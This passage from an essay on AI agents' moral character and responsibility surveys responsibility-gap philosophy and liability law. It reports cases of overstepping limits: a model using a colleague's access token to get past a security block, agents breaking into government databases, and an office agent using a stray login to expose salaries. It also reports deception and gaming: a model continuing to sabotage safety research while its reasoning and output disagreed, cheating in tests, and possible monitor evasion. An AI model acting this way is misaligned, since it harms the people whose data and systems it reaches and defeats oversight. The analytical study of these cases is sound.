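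Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) suggests that the episode was not typical. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without certain safeguards, scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and far better than an older model on Anthropic's measure of how well a model's actions agree with its stated views. But an average over many situations can hide what happens under pressure. In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 had to submit code and found the tool blocked for security reasons. It came across another employee's access token, wrote that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it. The office agent faced almost the same choice. In Podschwadek's terms, Mythos 5 had the moral belief but did not accept it as a guide to action.

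The pattern also appeared in a later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law but later moved towards similar arrangements.

### Correcting oneself

Bilgrami's condition, readiness to criticise oneself and do better, could be tested by putting an agent in the middle of a wrong and watching what it does next. Anthropic reports that UK AISI did this with a pre-release version of Mythos 5. The testers gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When it continued and the record included earlier reasoning, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed 69% of the time. A person committed to honest research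 would be expected to stop and tell someone if she found herself halfway through sabotaging it. UK AISI cautions that models may never face such a situation in ordinary use, since the testers had written the earlier misconduct for them.

Admissions are weaker evidence than changes in behaviour, since Anthropic's research model readily admitted its bias but rarely stopped acting on it. The office agent would provide stronger evidence if it noticed without prompting that it had opened the wrong folder, told the employee, and was more careful with the next one. Most agents remember too little between runs to learn from the mistake in this way, so their developers have to make the lasting correction.

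Lazar was asked what would convince him that a model had moral character. He said that the same question arises about people, and that researchers have more ways to answer it for models. He would accept a model that passed tests covering as many kinds of situation as possible, once nobody could think of another test designed to make it fail. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not meet that standard. The best agents at the end of 2026 come closer, though they often suspected they were being tested when they passed.

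## Who answers for harm done by an AI agent

Even an agent that had passed every conceivable test might expose forty employees' salaries. The employees would want to know who answers for it, and they could not wait for philosophers to agree on what the agent is. If the company treated the agent as a moral agent, it could ask the agent for an explanation, record a finding against it and retrain it. The company could not collect damages, because the agent owns nothing. It might also be tempted to blame only the agent and hold no one else responsible.

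Treating an AI agent as a moral agent does not excuse the people involved, even if the agent is fully responsible for the harm. One party's blame does not have to shrink when another's grows. If a night guard leaves a shop unlocked and a thief walks in, the guard is still to blame for leaving it unlocked. The more serious worry is that nobody is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, and so has control over the machine.

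Machines that learn upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for harm. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no part was faulty, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

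In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) described an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible instead. He also thought that someone must be responsible for killing even an enemy, and that the families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

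Applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. Someone is responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it.
2. The maker did not have enough control, because nobody could foresee what the agent would do.
3. The user did not have enough control, because the agent chose the means.
4. The agent itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody is responsible for the act.

The premise about users has become more plausible as models have turned into agents. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability, points out that when a model drafts an email, the user sees the text and decides what to do with it. But the employee who asked the office agent for a spreadsheet got one and may never have learned about the login.

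### Foreseeing the kind of act

The premise about makers is much easier to attack. Matthias's lift kept learning after it was sold, whereas a developer can usually test the same fixed model that it sells. No developer could predict that the agent would use this colleague's login that morning, but responsibility doesn't require such specific foresight. A firework maker can't predict where each rocket will land but must still warn the crowd to stand back. Anyone who rewards agents for results without checking their methods can foresee that some agents will use forbidden ones. Matthias allowed in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

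Medsker and Virmani (2026) likewise argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to accommodate new technology. Even if resenting the machine is pointless, people can still demand an explanation from those who built it.

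Soldiers are as autonomous as anyone, yet a commander who knows that they are likely to murder prisoners and does nothing shares the guilt. So Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's actions is false of human beings. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke accordingly looks to the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many people.

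*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's picture as incoherent because it contains a machine that makes genuine decisions but is responsible for none of them. On this view, the machine is either a real agent, which answers for itself, or the product of many people's choices, in which case we should ask which of them chose badly. But a dog decides to chase a cat without being responsible for it, so Sparrow's picture may be coherent. The problem is that the dog's owner can still be responsible for what it does, and someone may likewise be responsible for what the machine does.

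Responsibility for harm done by an AI agent is often shared by many parties rather than missing. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, find it spread over users, model providers, the developers of the surrounding software and the companies that deploy it, among others. Each may have done something that would have been harmless without the others' actions. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give victims' families someone to address, but it would not make that person deserve the blame.

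### Punishment that nobody deserves

John Danaher defended a narrower gap in 2016. Compensation is not the difficulty, because the law can make somebody pay without finding anybody at fault. Punishment is different, at least for those who think it has to be deserved:

1. When somebody suffers a serious wrong, people want to see someone punished who deserves it.
2. As machines do more, they will cause more of the harms that provoke this wish.
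3. Machines cannot deserve punishment, and often no human will have done anything bad enough to deserve it either.
4. So people will more often want a punishment that nobody deserves.

Suppose an agent wipes a hospital's records to free up storage, and patients die. A person who did that knowingly might go to prison for years. An engineer who overlooked one faulty training task among thousands was at worst careless and deserves far less punishment. Danaher called this a retribution gap. The replies to Matthias don't close it, because they show that somebody is responsible, but not for anything as grave as what happened. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's earlier warning about insisting on holding someone responsible, which was that the officer might end up entirely responsible for acts over which the officer had no control.

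People who think that nobody deserves to suffer will not object if there is no one to punish for harm done by an AI agent, just as there is no one to punish when an earthquake kills people. But others would still want to punish someone despite the philosophical argument, and they could easily choose the wrong person.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In 2026 the argument about responsibility turned to the word "rogue", which news reports used to describe agents that had broken into outside systems. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objected that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and so gives companies a way to avoid responsibility. In the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, in which its agents had got into government databases, Higgins saw no sign that anyone had forbidden them to do so.

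Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about a brief on the Hugging Face attack by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result, rather than a failure, of a system whose makers gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. The panel had said that words like "goal" and "cheat" were only shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief does not keep to this, for instance when it describes agents that "willingly" risked their reward for the group. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already made a similar criticism of the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who develop and train it.

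Others think the danger is real enough to need a strong word. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* calls rogue agents "a documented reality", but adds that their autonomy gives nobody legal immunity. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as much as Higgins does, but still treats the incidents as alarming.

The critics are right about where the responsibility lies, but some of them describe the agents badly. Higgins's account doesn't fit the model that posted its contest results in public after OpenAI had told it to use only Slack. Harmful shortcuts also don't follow simply from the goal and the setting, since different models in the same setting cheated at vastly different rates in Gray Swan's tests. Something about the model affects how often it cheats, and people who refuse to describe it will have trouble noticing when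 it gets worse.

Describing a model's harmful tendency need not excuse anyone. A man who says his dog is vicious admits that he knew of the danger, without shifting the blame to the dog. Similarly, a developer that reports its model's tendency to break into other people's systems takes on a heavier duty to contain it.

People were responsible for some of the conduct in these cases, such as the delay in reporting one of them, whether or not the agent counts as a moral agent. One of the September cases involved non-public files in a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health scheme. According to Genende, in *Why AI Agents Lack Morality Despite Their Complex Behaviour*, OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox.

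### An expert panel and the nearest employee

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed with a related claim, that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 experts who responded, 21 agreed (55%) or strongly agreed (17%), and people have since quoted the combined figure of 72%. Another 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports these results from the original article by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe.

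The figure summarizes expert opinion and is not evidence that such governance has failed anywhere. The experts' reasons are more useful. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, said that autonomy in the engineering sense is not moral or legal autonomy, and that responsibility disappears when people confuse them: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the panel's majority, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine to treat agents as autonomous when little is at stake.

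Renieris and colleagues recommend naming a human who is accountable for every decision. They also recommend governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles notes that a company will find it much easier to put a person's name on a form than to govern the whole system.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame,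 although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand.

Office workers can end up in the same position. SmarterArticles reports a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs the AI system made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One worker said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The study shows how a person can remain answerable for a decision after losing the power to make it, but it cannot show how common this is, because the sample was small and the researchers had picked contrasting cases.

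In the salary case, the people closest to the violation are the employee who asked for the spreadsheet and the colleague who left a login in a document. The colleague was careless. But the office was full of stray logins, and the company had put an agent there that would use any it found. Dismissing the colleague would leave the agent just as likely to do it again. A fair test of responsibility is whether the person could have seen the violation coming and had the authority and time to stop it. Somebody who must approve 300 actions an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is too little time for useful control.

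### Employees, products and tigers

Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?*, thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. Lawyers have mostly worked by comparison with things the law already covers:

| Comparison | Who pays | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Careless supervision | The company using the agent | It did not take reasonable care |
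| Employee | The employer | The employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| Defective product | The maker or seller | A defect caused the harm |
| Wild animal | The keeper | The animal caused the harm |

An office agent is most naturally compared to an employee. In a passage in TidBITS' *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a company would answer for a human writer's errors and should not escape liability by using a machine, because the law would otherwise reward companies for replacing people. *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (2025) describes how a company might be liable for choosing an agent without checking it properly, for supervising it badly, or simply for being the employer of whoever did the harm.

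Treating an AI agent like an employee raises two difficulties. An employer is usually liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so if a machine cannot be careless, there is no carelessness for the employer to answer for. Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether the same act would have been wrong if a human assistant had done it. The second difficulty is that employers influence their staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on agents that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

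A tiger's owner can be held liable without anyone showing that the tiger did wrong. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior compares AI to a wild animal and favours strict liability, under which the owner pays for harm however careful he was. Lior admits that this is not a popular view. Strict liability would be harsh on a company whose agent only books meeting rooms. A group at Harvard has proposed a more graduated approach, based on how medieval English law distinguished dogs, foxes and wolves.

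Genende uses a much older rule, the biblical law of the goring ox. If an ox killed someone, its owner was not to blame unless the ox had gored before and the owner had been warned but had not kept it in. This is a rather good answer to Matthias. The first goring may be unforeseeable, but the owner can't as easily say that about the second. Similarly, a developer that has published a report on one break-in can hardly claim to be surprised by the next.

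According to the law firm Jones Walker, California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't decide between the developer and the company that deployed the agent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the remaining gaps mostly concern developers. Medsker and Virmani note that lawmakers in Europe have withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability.

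### What blame is for

All these rules determine who pays for the harm. Blame also serves other purposes. Which of them does a company achieve by correcting or retraining the model?

Retraining works best as a means of reform. A reprimand changes at most one employee, whereas retraining changes every later copy of the model, including those that never opened a salary file. A reprimand is meant to work by getting the person to see what was wrong, but retraining may work without that understanding. It can also teach the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the violation, so the company needs to test whether the model has changed rather than rely on its apology.

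Punishing an AI agent mostly fails to deter other agents. Thieves are deterred when they hear that another thief was punished and fear the same, but a penalty in training only changes what the model being trained tends to do. Penalties can deter the people who decide how much to spend on precautions. For example, a monitor might cost £20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious leak from 5% to 1%. If a leak costs its victims £1 million and the company has to pay all of it, the monitor saves the company an average of £40,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If the company only faces a £100,000 fine, the monitor saves it £4,000 a year, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it. Blaming the agent instead of the company weakens the incentive to take precautions even more than a small fine does.

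Repairing harm takes money and sometimes work. An agent can help by restoring a file it deleted or listing the people who saw the salaries, and this ought to be part of its job. But Trent (2026) observes in *Don't Blame the Bot* that an agent cannot absorb the cost of a mistake or explain itself to a regulator. Its apology is also not worth much if its next run starts with no memory of apologizing. The forty employees need compensation from the company and a reason to trust the company with their data again.

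Philosophers such as Pamela Hieronymi and Angela Smith regard protest as central to blame. Someone who has been wronged objects to the suggestion that it is acceptable to treat her like that. Retraining an agent doesn't answer the objection, because a company could do it overnight, purely to protect its sales, and never admit to the employees that they had a claim to privacy. To answer the protest properly, someone must acknowledge that claim, and at present only the company can.

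So correcting the model achieves much of one purpose of blame and little of the other three, which require people or institutions. This is a practical reason not to hold the agent responsible in their place, even if it turned out to be a moral agent.

### Standards without blame

People can still hold the agent itself to a standard. Aviation authorities ground a pilot whose eyesight has failed. Passenger safety justifies this strict rule and its serious consequences for the pilot, even though nobody thinks the pilot did wrong. A company can revoke an office agent's access to the files after a single violation on the same grounds, without first establishing whether the agent understood what it was doing.

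Five years after describing the gap, Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposed criteria for a purely legal responsibility that avoids the question of whether machines have minds. He suggested that Bernd Stahl's idea of "quasi-responsibility" might help. Stahl proposed that we could ascribe something like responsibility to computers because doing so has good effects, without claiming that they are persons. The idea is safe as long as those effects follow. Quasi-responsibility would protect people if it meant that the agent had to be registered and pass tests, and that a human authority could withdraw it, but not if it let a company avoid blame by naming its agent as the responsible party.

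Companies can hold an agent to a stricter standard than a person. We forgive an employee who breaks a rule once under pressure, partly because dismissal would hurt him and partly because he may learn from being forgiven. As far as anyone knows, neither reason applies to an agent. If agents turned out to be able to suffer or to deserve a hearing, companies would have to reconsider how they withdraw and retrain them, but they would still be entitled to deny payroll access to an agent that uses other people's logins.
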